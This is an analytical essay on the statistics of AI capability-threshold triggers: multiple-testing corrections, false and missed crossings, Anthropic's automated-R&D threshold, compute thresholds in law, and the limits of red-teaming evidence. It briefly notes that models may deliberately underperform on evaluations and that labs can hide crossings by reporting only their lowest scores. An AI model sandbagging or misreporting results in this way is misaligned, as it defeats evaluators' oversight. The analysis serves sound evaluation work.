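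The closely related Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the largest i that meets the same condition, with a chosen level q in place of 0.05, and flags the i tests with the smallest p-values. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of flagged tests that are false alarms, counted as zero when nothing is flagged. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, give an example with 200 regions of data. If all 200 were empty, a plain 5% cut would flag ten on average. In their simulated search, ten regions contained a real signal, and the procedure with q set at 10% flagged all ten along with two empty ones.

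Two false entries out of twelve would matter little to an "any" trigger with a collective response, since the ten true ones would justify firing it anyway. If no model has crossed, every entry is false, and the procedure keeps the chance of listing any model at or below q. The share of false entries matters more under a rule like the EU's, where each provider has its own trigger, because every false entry puts duties on a company that shouldn't have them.

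Both guarantees depend on some knowledge of how the errors are related. Araz and Spannowsky note a version that holds however the errors are related, but it divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/m, which is about 5.4 for 120 tests.

### Repeated looks at the same lab

The 120 tests already include one round of testing for each of a lab's five releases. Labs may also test unfinished models, or retest a finished one after finding better ways to draw out its abilities. With three rounds per release, the same rule would depend on 360 tests a year, and the chance of a false crossing would rise from 70% to 97%. Grosso and colleagues call this the "look-elsewhen" effect, since an excess can appear at different times as well as in different places.

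A correction therefore needs to specify the period it covers. A trigger with a 5% chance of a false alarm each year has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten years. To keep the total chance below 5% over the life of the rule, a drafter could allow 2.5% in the first year, 1.25% in the second and so on. But the threshold would then rise every year as the labs approached it.

E-values offer another way to allow for repeated checks. An e-value is a score for evidence that averages no more than 1 if no model has crossed. Testers can start at 1 and multiply by a new e-value after each result. If no model has crossed, the chance that the running score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks it. This method has a weakness for AI because the model being tested changes. A long run of unremarkable results from older models would push the score down, so when a new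 model did cross, testers would need more evidence to raise the score enough to fire the trigger.

### How often a reported crossing is true

An error rate of 1% doesn't mean that a reported crossing has a 99% chance of being true. That depends also on how many models have really crossed. Let t be the average number of the 120 tests each year that involve a model truly over the threshold, d the chance that a test detects such a model, and f the chance that a test wrongly flags one that is not over it. By Bayes' rule, the share of reported crossings that are true is

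t × d / (t × d + (120 − t) × f).

Suppose one of the 120 tests involves a true crossing, which the test detects 80% of the time. The tests then produce an average of 0.8 true and 1.19 false reports of crossings a year, so only 40% of reported crossings are true. The table shows how this share changes with the number of true crossings and with the bar. Moving to the Bonferroni bar cuts the detection rate for the same model from 80% to 43%.

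| Tests per year with a true crossing | Share true, bar at 2.3 standard errors | Share true, bar at 3.3 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (one every ten years) | 6% | 46% |
| 1 | 40% | 90% |
| 10 | 88% | 99% |

The same positive result is therefore less likely to be true when capabilities are far from the threshold than when several labs are close to it. Independently repeating a positive test would help more than the higher bar. With one true crossing a year, requiring the model to pass twice at the lower bar would raise the share of true reports from 40% to 98% and still detect 64% of true crossings. But errors in the two tests must have different causes. If the answers to a set of questions have leaked, asking the same questions again will produce the same false result.

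### How many months the noise is worth

Some false reports can also be treated as early ones, because AI capability keeps rising. If a model is wrongly reported to be over the threshold, a successor may really cross it within months, and the time between the false report and the real crossing measures how early the trigger fired.

Suppose that true capability rises by r doublings a month and reaches the threshold at month 0, so that at month t it is r × t doublings above the threshold, or below it if t is negative. Testers take several readings, each equal to the true capability plus an error. If M is the largest of the errors, the highest reading is r × t + M. It reaches the threshold when r × t + M = 0, which gives t = −M/r. On average, then,

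months early = expected largest error ÷ rate of progress.

The largest of ten errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, the same number used to calculate the lead of the first of ten labs. If the errors have a standard deviation of half a doubling, the largest averages 0.77 doublings. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, this makes the trigger fire 0.77 × 3.6 ≈ 2.8 months early. If progress were half as fast, the same errors would make it fire 5.5 months early.

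This calculation assumes that each test's error stays the same from month to month. With monthly testing, drawing ten new errors each time would make the date only about eight days earlier still. Capability rises by more than half a standard deviation of the error each month, so there are few months in which a new error could cause an early crossing.

The calculation also assumes that all ten readings are of equally capable models, or of a single model. Noise matters much less when labs differ in capability. If the true crossing dates of ten labs have a standard deviation of six months, and an error of half a doubling shifts each measured date by 1.8 months, the measured dates have a standard deviation of √(6² + 1.8²), or about 6.26 months. The first measured crossing then comes 1.54 × 0.26 months, or about 12 days, before the first true one. The lab with the highest reading is usually one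 that really is ahead, because most of the others would need a very large error to overtake it.

These results assume that the trigger fires when a reading reaches the threshold. Setting the bar 2.3 standard errors above the threshold delays the trigger by about 4.2 months, so with ten equal labs it fires 1.4 months late on average instead of 2.8 months early. The Bonferroni correction raises the bar by another 1.01 standard errors, or about half a doubling, which delays the trigger by a further 1.8 months.

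At the current pace, then, the correction greatly reduces false alarms and adds less than two months of delay. Whether the reduction justifies the delay depends on what could happen in that time, during which the best model's time horizon would grow by about 40%. The calculation also leaves out gross errors, such as the leaked answers that put lab D over the threshold 28 months early. Errors that large would be practically impossible if errors followed a bell curve, and raising the threshold by one standard error wouldn't prevent the false crossings they cause.

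### Criteria joined by "or"

A rule can create more chances of error without covering more labs. If a model counts as over the threshold when it passes either of two tests, each with an independent 1% error rate, then the 120 assessments contain 240 chances of error. The yearly chance of a false crossing rises from 70% to 91%. If a model has to pass both tests to count, the yearly chance falls to about 1%.

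More tests also catch more true crossings when any one of them can set off the trigger. If two tests each detect a dangerous model 80% of the time and their misses are independent, they will detect it 96% of the time when either result is enough, but only 64% of the time when both are required. Adding criteria with "or" makes sense when each could catch something the others would miss, but drafters should still count each one as another chance for a false crossing.

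### Anthropic's automated-R&D threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development (R&D) has two criteria, either of which is enough, and the second has two parts that must both hold. Under the wording in force, from the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that is probably related to the automation of AI research. The company announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold.

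For dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the usual rate, or two years' worth in one year. If models normally improved ninefold in a year, measured as an equivalent increase in training compute, a doubled rate would mean about 81-fold. The new rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

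There are therefore three ways to meet the threshold: replacement of the researchers, an observed doubling and an expected doubling. The remaining conditions, joined by "and", rule out some false crossings. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows why the automation condition is needed. The best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time labs turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. That is nearly a doubling, but it coincided with a new way of training models and is not evidence that AI was doing the research.

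Anthropic revised the threshold in July partly because the earlier wording left one case unclear. AI might be greatly speeding up progress while other factors slowed it down, so that the overall rate stayed constant. Anthropic decided that this case would not count, because the threshold is meant to capture the beginning of dramatic self-improvement. It acknowledged that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

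On 5 November, METR published an outside estimate of the acceleration. Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

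Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Each alternative analysis is also another test, and someone who ran them all and reported only the highest result would probably find a doubling whether or not there was one. METR guarded against this by publishing the range, but the range includes the threshold, so it can't show whether there was a doubling.

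According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The two organisations had already differed over Anthropic's August risk report, which covered its models as of 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of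 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not.

Anthropic made its own announcement in the documents for its planned public share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of them. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written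 that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Anthropic relies on expectations because much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research that produced it is over. Anthropic has admitted that it recognized an earlier acceleration only afterwards, which supports this. A strict statistical test would lengthen the lag. If the error stayed as large as METR's interval implies, the measured acceleration would have to reach roughly 2.9 before anyone could conclude, with a 1% error rate, that the true figure was above 2.

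Outsiders can't check the "expect" criterion because Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. But the public evidence gives no good reason to call the announcement a false alarm. The observed rate of about 1.9 is already close to 2, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, which would make the announcement late. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

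How much certainty the announcement needed also depends on the response. Meeting the threshold doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to pause. The company plans to record all critical AI development activity, do ambitious security research and submit its risk reports to outside review. Those measures would be useful even if the doubling came a few months later than expected. On 10 November Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold, and in early December it still listed the July version of the policy as current.

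## How many independent tries there are

Every correction for false crossings depends on n, the number of tries. In the example with 120 tests, n was easy to count because the numbers of labs, models and risk areas were fixed. Under a real rule, people can reasonably disagree about whether to count labs, models, versions or test runs. The tries also share causes of error, so ten of them are usually less likely to produce a false alarm than ten independent ones.

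### What counts as one try

Suppose again that six labs together release 30 models a year and that testers examine each model in four risk areas. The testers now also run every test with both a small and a large reasoning budget, five times with each. If any single run can set off the trigger, there are 1,200 tries a year. The table shows the threshold the Bonferroni correction gives under each way of counting to keep the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5%.

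| What counts as a try | n | Bar, in standard errors above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab | 6 | 2.4 |
| Each model | 30 | 2.9 |
| Each model in each risk area | 120 | 3.3 |
| The same, in each setting | 240 | 3.5 |
| Every run | 1,200 | 3.9 |

A result three standard errors above the threshold counts as a crossing if n is 6 or 30, but not if n is 120 or more. So anyone who picks n after seeing the result can often pick the conclusion too. A lab facing a pause can count the 1,200 runs, a campaigner who wants the pause can count only the six labs, and both can call this a look-elsewhere correction.

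Settling the counting rule before testing starts prevents this. The rule has to be a procedure rather than a fixed number, because nobody knows in January how many models will come out by December. It should count every result that could have set off the trigger.

Runs that a lab doesn't report are the hardest to count, and an auditor would need a log of every run to count them. If a lab tests ten equally capable versions of a model and publishes only the best score, outsiders see one test, with a score that is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. With dangerous capabilities, a lab may prefer to publish the lowest score instead. A model with a 75% chance of reaching the bar in one run has only a 42% chance of reaching it in all of three independent runs, so a lab that ran three and reported the lowest would hide more than half of such crossings. Correcting for a larger number of runs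 would raise the bar and hide even more.

Even the number of models depends on the purpose of the count. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The EU also ignores most modifications. A company that modifies an existing model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that developers in California and New York must publish a transparency report for each substantially modified version of a frontier model. A base model with ten such versions would therefore require eleven reports in California, though Epoch would count it once.

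### The compute thresholds in force

Laws on advanced AI usually use training compute to define which models they cover. The EU AI Act's threshold was still 10^25 operations as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. California, New York and Illinois use a threshold ten times higher, 10^26. California's law has applied since January 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date for the other two. All three states put heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so far fewer companies face those duties than could train a covered model.

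The state laws also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) toward the total. The Illinois General Assembly's bill text has the same rule as the other two. A model whose original training took 9 × 10^25 operations would therefore cross the threshold if its developer used another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning.

A federal threshold might be lower. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that on 30 November 2026 Sacks criticised a proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOPs because it could raise costs for smaller developers. He put the leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times the cutoff.

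Fixed thresholds cover more models every year, because developers keep using more compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest training run will be a tenth of the largest run's size about 17 months later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), recommends that lawmakers provide ways to update thresholds and, if necessary, replace the metric itself.

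### A forecast of the number of models

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how fast these populations will grow. They projected how much compute developers would use for training each year, then divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. The ranges below are 90% intervals for the total number of models by each date.

| Training compute | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
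|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 operations | 51 to 119 (median 77) | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 operations | 12 to 38 (median 24) | 45 to 148 |

The threshold could instead move with the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect about 7 models a year to use at least about a third as much compute as that run, about 15 to use at least a tenth, and 21 or 22 to use at least about a thirtieth. These numbers stay roughly stable through 2028 because the threshold rises along with the models' compute.

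The number of models tested affects the chance of a false alarm. If testers examine each model once, with an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging it, the chance of at least one false crossing by the end of 2028 is between 64% and 95% for all models above 10^25, and between 36% and 77% for those above 10^26. A moving threshold slows the accumulation of errors but doesn't stop it. If it covers 15 new models a year, the chance of a false crossing stays at 14% each year, which adds up to 45% over four years.

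Epoch AI's projections make the stable numbers look less certain. In its median scenario, the number of notable models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute grows by 11% a year, to 11 in 2030. Its aggressive scenario has 56 such models that year, and its conservative scenario has 3, with only one or two developers still able to afford the largest runs.

### The forecast and the known models

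By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that probably used at least 10^25 operations, and it could not rule out another 22. The earliest of the 33, GPT-4, came out in March 2023, so known models had crossed that threshold at about 1.2 a month. Another 18 months at that rate would bring the total to about 55 by the end of 2026. If all 22 doubtful models belong on the list, both the starting point and the rate are higher, and the same calculation gives about 92. Both figures fall within Kumar and Manning's range of 51 to 119. The lower one is near the bottom, as expected, because the calculation assumes no acceleration.

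The forecast for 10^26 is harder to check. Epoch's list has only two models above that threshold, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Claude Opus 4 may not belong there because Epoch thinks it probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations. Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knows of, used about 5 × 10^26. The number of known models above 10^26 is still far below even 12.

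Some large models have also turned out smaller than the earlier trend implied. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in pretraining, the main first stage of training, than the model before it, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 operations for GPT-5's total compute, above the EU's line but below the American ones.

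Those known models don't refute the forecast, because developers often keep their training compute secret and Epoch's list predates the last year and a half of releases. If Sacks is right that leading models are now near 10^27, the 10^26 line is one order of magnitude below the frontier. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 models a year in that range, so a total between 12 and 38 would be unsurprising. In May 2025, Epoch forecast about 30 models by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 in its more extreme scenarios. But the two forecasts appeared within weeks of each other and both extrapolate earlier trends, so their agreement adds less support than agreement between two unrelated methods would.

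The number of models near any threshold is also uncertain because compute estimates are rough. Epoch AI labels its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. At a factor of 10, a model estimated at 5 × 10^25 could fall on either side of both the EU and the American thresholds.

Official records will eventually help with the count. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, though the Commission may protect trade secrets (European Commission, *Article 52*). A wider EU duty to publish a summary of training data gives a different number, because it also covers general-purpose models well below 10^25 FLOP. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab found 39 summaries and thought that 20 more models should have had one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*).

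Public lists omit models that their developers hide. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* calculates that about $31 million of hardware would be enough to train a model past the EU's threshold using clusters too small for any proposed registration rule to cover. Passing 10^26 the same way would take $3.8 billion, so hidden models are far more plausible at the EU's threshold than at 10^26.

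### Errors that labs share

The calculations so far have treated each model's error as independent, which is seldom realistic. Labs often use the same benchmarks, so a mistake in an answer key affects all their scores. They also train on some of the same web pages, so when a test's answers leak onto the web, several labs' models may learn them. Similar training methods can also lead models to do well on the same kind of question for the same superficial reason.

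Some developers also train models on the outputs of other models, a technique called distillation. New York's original law counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, until amendments in March 2026 removed that test. Under an "any" trigger, each distilled model is another chance for a false crossing. But it is likely to share many of the original model's quirks, so it adds less than one full independent try.

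As with crossing dates earlier, each lab's test error combines a common error, which affects every lab equally, with one of its own. If the errors of any two labs have correlation ρ, the expected largest error is again √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the errors were independent. For ten labs with ρ = 0.8, it is 0.447 × 1.54, or 0.69 standard errors instead of 1.54.

In the earlier example, ten equally capable models were approaching a threshold, and the standard error was half a doubling of capability. Noise made the trigger fire 2.8 months early on average. If the models' measurement errors have a correlation of 0.8, it fires about 1.2 months early.

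Correlation between the labs' errors lowers the average of the largest error but widens its spread. When the errors are independent, the largest of ten has a standard deviation of 0.59 standard errors. At ρ = 0.8 the standard deviation rises to 0.93, because every lab moves up or down with the common error. The trigger's date is therefore less biased but also less reliable, and it may well come late if the benchmark happens to understate what all the models can do.

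### The effective number of tries

The effective number of tries is the number of independent tests that would give the same chance of a false alarm as the correlated tests actually made. If each test has a false-alarm chance p and the whole set has a chance P of producing at least one, then

effective number of tries = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p).

The table applies this to ten tests with p = 1% and errors that follow a bell curve.

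| Correlation ρ | Expected largest error, in standard errors | Chance of at least one false crossing | Effective number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 9.6% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 6.7% | 6.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.34 | 2.2% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0% | 1 |

Ten tests behave like one or two only if they are very similar. A drafter who assumes labs are "all basically the same" and makes no correction would be off by a factor of four at ρ = 0.8.

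Ignoring the correlation is a smaller mistake. The Bonferroni correction for ten tests sets each test's error rate at 0.5%, which at ρ = 0.8 gives a total false-alarm chance of 2.2% instead of the intended 5%. Raising each test's rate to 1.3% would bring the total back to 5% and lower the threshold by about 0.35 standard errors. At METR's doubling time and with the same half-doubling error, the trigger would fire about 19 days sooner. That delay is small enough to accept when nobody has a good estimate of ρ.

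ρ is hard to estimate because testers see only scores, which mix error with true ability. Physicists can simulate an experiment in which the particle doesn't exist. AI testers can approximate this by running the full set of tests on many models that are certainly below the threshold, such as older or deliberately weakened ones, and counting how often at least one test flags at least one model. That gives P without estimating ρ. It would still miss errors specific to new models, such as scores inflated by test answers that leaked after the older models finished training.

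The effective number of tries also rises as the bar gets stricter. In the same example, it goes from 4.0 to 4.4 when each test's error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, because results that clear a very strict bar are more often due to one lab's unusual luck than to the common error alone. A rule that uses one effective number for every bar will therefore be slightly wrong for most of them.

### When several labs appear to cross together

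Correlated errors make false alarms less frequent, but each one involves more labs. Ten tests with a 1% error rate produce an average of 0.1 false crossings whether or not their errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, a false alarm involves 1.05 labs on average, so it nearly always appears at only one lab. At ρ = 0.8 it involves 2.5 labs, and at ρ = 0.95 more than four. People who see several labs cross the threshold in the same month may take this as confirmation, but a shared error would produce the same pattern.

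How much does agreement add? If ten labs' models are equally capable and their readings are independent, averaging the readings cuts the standard error to about a third. In general, n correlated readings are worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones for estimating an average. With ten labs and ρ = 0.8, that comes to 1.2. So the same ten readings count as four tries when the question is how often one of them will be wrong, and as barely more than one when the question is how much they confirm each other.

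A flaw that affects every lab's test raises the risk of a false alarm even more. If a trigger fires when at least three of five labs cross a threshold, and each lab's test has an independent 1% chance of a false crossing, the chance of a false alarm is about 1 in 100,000. If there is also a 1% chance that the benchmark has a flaw that would put all five labs over the threshold, the chance rises to about 1 in 100, a thousand times higher. Requiring all five labs to cross wouldn't reduce it.

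If there is a 1% chance that the benchmark has this same flaw, which would make every lab pass, then positive results can multiply the odds of a true crossing by at most 100, no matter how many labs report them. Positive results on two tests with unrelated errors, each with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, would multiply the odds by 6,400.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute are a real example from 2025. When a developer has published too little to calculate the compute directly, Epoch often infers it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute on the curve that matches the new model's score and takes the median across all available benchmarks.

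To check the method, Epoch applied it to models whose compute it already knew, leaving each out of the data used to fit the curves. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25. When Epoch left out Meta's whole Llama 3 family, it estimated 2.0 × 10^25 for a model in that family that had used 6.3 × 10^24. Both estimates were above the EU's threshold although the true figures were below it, so a regulator relying on this method alone would have wrongly concluded that two labs in two countries had crossed it.

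Taking the median protects against one bad benchmark, but not against an error that affects every benchmark. Developers keep getting better scores from the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models overstates the compute of newer ones, whichever lab made them. For this reason, Epoch fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Llama 3. It also declined to estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, a later model that probably used less than its scores would suggest.

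For some models, Epoch could use evidence other than benchmark scores. It estimated GPT-4's compute from the hardware and the length of the training run, and Llama 3.1-405B's from the size of the model and its training data. An error in a benchmark curve would not affect those estimates. If a model's benchmark scores and its hardware both put it above the threshold, the hardware estimate is much better confirmation than benchmark scores from ten more labs.

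## What clean results from every lab can show

A trigger can also fail because of a missed crossing, meaning a real crossing that no test or report detects. One sound positive result is enough to show that some lab has crossed a threshold. It is harder to support the claim that no lab has crossed one, because that claim covers every lab, including those that nobody has tested.

Suppose ten labs each have an independent 10% chance of having crossed the threshold, and a test detects 80% of true crossings and wrongly flags 1% of other models. A positive result makes it about 90% likely that the lab has crossed. A clean result lowers a lab's chance to about 2%, but if all ten labs get clean results, there is still a 20% chance that at least one of them has crossed. To bring that below 5%, the test would have to detect more than 95% of true crossings.

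### No successes in n attempts

If a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails all n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if testers see no successes in n attempts, they can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. For example, if the model fails all 300 attempts, this upper bound is about 1%.

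The approximation works well for more than about 30 attempts. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at its cyber range, and the exact limit for ten is 26%. A model that completes the range one time in ten would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that a trial didn't find. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a trial to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. For AI the last question may matter most, because the limit applies only to the success rate under the testers' own method. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one kind of software vulnerability. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% with one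 attempt and 100% with several.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish the minimum a model can do but not the maximum. That seems too strong for very weak models. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and argues that developers can rule out a capability if they demonstrate a large margin of safety. But a model near the threshold has no such margin, so the conclusion still holds where a reliable answer matters most for a trigger.

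A claim about many models needs more attempts on each. In *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) study what researchers can say about categories, such as species or mutations, that never appear in a sample. If each model is a category and each success an appearance, the simplest limit that holds for all M models at once is

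ln(M/0.05)/n.

This gives a limit of 3.0/n for one model, 5.3/n for ten and 7.8/n for 120. With 300 clean attempts on each of 120 models, the limit is 2.6% instead of the 1% for a single model. Lowering it to 1% would take about 780 attempts on each model, or more than 90,000 in total. Setting M to the number of models that had no successes would make it depend on the results, and Colombi and colleagues warn that the limit would then fail more often than it should.

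### Testing for absence

Most statistical tests assume that there is no effect and look for evidence against that assumption. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proposes a one-sided test that looks for evidence that a capability is absent. Testers choose a success rate p₀ that would be unsafe, then check whether the results are strong enough to conclude that the model's true rate is lower.

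If p₀ is 1%, 299 attempts without a success are enough to show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 1%. A test with only 100 attempts is underpowered, meaning that no result could support the claim, because a model with a 1% rate would produce no successes 37% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published data and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The tests were too small to show that the models weren't dangerous, though this isn't evidence that the models were dangerous.

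A test can also be too small to clear a harmless model. Suppose a model counts as harmless if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. If the test allows no successes in 299 attempts, this model has a 26% chance of not being cleared. A test with 628 attempts can allow two successes and still give a model with a 1% success rate at most a 5% chance of passing. The harmless model would pass this larger test 97% of the time.

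Testers can avoid some of these attempts by checking the evidence as they go and stopping once it is strong enough either way. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that this sequential method needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. In the example, the average would fall from 628 to roughly 390. They also adapt the Bonferroni and Simes corrections to claims about several capabilities at once.

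### A clean record and a single observed harm

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its failures. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares a clean red-teaming record with one that contains a single harmful output. Kaur calculates how far each result shifts the odds between the hypothesis that the model produces harmful outputs at a suspected rate and the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate.

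With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, and a suspected rate of 1%, a clean record favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Kaur calculates that this is 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed harm carries. That supports clean records less than it seems to, because the single harm is also evidence of safety in this case. A model with a 1% rate would be expected to produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, not one.

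For rates below about 0.13%, the single harm is stronger evidence than a clean record. At 0.1%, the harm shifts the odds towards the higher rate by a factor of 1.5, and a clean record shifts them towards the lower rate by a factor of 1.3. At 0.01%, the harm provides 26 times as much evidence as a clean record, because a clean record is likely under both hypotheses.

For many tripwires, the important question is whether a model can do something at all, which Kaur treats separately. One harmful output that testers can reproduce nearly settles the question, provided their method rarely gives false positives. A clean record is almost no evidence that the model lacks the capability, because a capable model that rarely shows the behaviour would usually have a clean record too. This comparison is more relevant to an "any" trigger that depends on a capability.

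Kaur also calculates how often a dangerous model would produce a clean result. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would do so on AdvBench 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 2,995 prompts, but the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100. For a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. For a rate of 0.01%, testers would need about 30,000.

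These figures treat every prompt as independent, though many are variations on the same template. If a benchmark has 25 versions of each prompt and their results have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. Outsiders can seldom make this adjustment. In nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials, and none with the information needed to correct for correlated prompts.

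Tests that better distinguish dangerous models from safe ones can provide more evidence than extra prompts. Suppose an expert's attack campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would shift the odds towards safety by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe models, its failure would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The rates are Kaur's illustrations. To measure the 90% figure, testers need a positive control, which is a model they already know to be dangerous. Almost no lab reports such a measurement, and there may be no positive control for the first model to gain a new capability.

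### Tests that lose sensitivity

Testing can also become less sensitive as models become more dangerous. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a theoretical model of this on a scale of danger from 0 to 10. The testers' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has detected, and the model assumes no false alarms, so the estimate can only be too low. If tests detect danger at a constant rate r per level and the threshold is at 5, the chance that an AI system reaches level 10 without anyone detecting the crossing is

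e^(−5r).

In the weaker of two examples, r is about 0.5 and the chance of a miss is just under 10%. If r falls to 0.1 beyond level 6 because evaluators lack the resources to build harder tests, the chance rises to 40%. If the threshold lies beyond that drop, the chance exceeds 80%, even in the other example, where the earlier tests were four times as sensitive.

The average delay before testers detect a crossing doesn't show this decline. When sensitivity falls beyond level 6 in the weaker example, that delay shortens from 1.5 time steps to 1.27, because many crossings that testers would have detected late now go undetected and drop out of the average.

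Bova and colleagues expect competition to cause such drops, because labs racing to release first leave less time for testing and invest less in new tests. Models may also deliberately underperform. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for greater dangers. Their numbers are illustrative, and they found it difficult to infer real sensitivities from published evaluations. But such drops are a particular problem for an "any" trigger, because it depends on the first model to reach a given level, and testers have had no earlier model at that level to help them prepare.

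### Corrections that hide a true crossing

In the earlier example, the Bonferroni correction for 120 tests cut the chance of detecting a dangerous model from 80% to 43%. The table gives the chance of missing the same model after correcting for other numbers of tests.

| Number of tries in the correction | Chance of missing the model |
|---|---|
| 6 | 22% |
| 30 | 41% |
| 120 | 57% |
| 1,200 | 78% |

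Other labs can't make up for a miss at the first crossing, because none of them has crossed yet.

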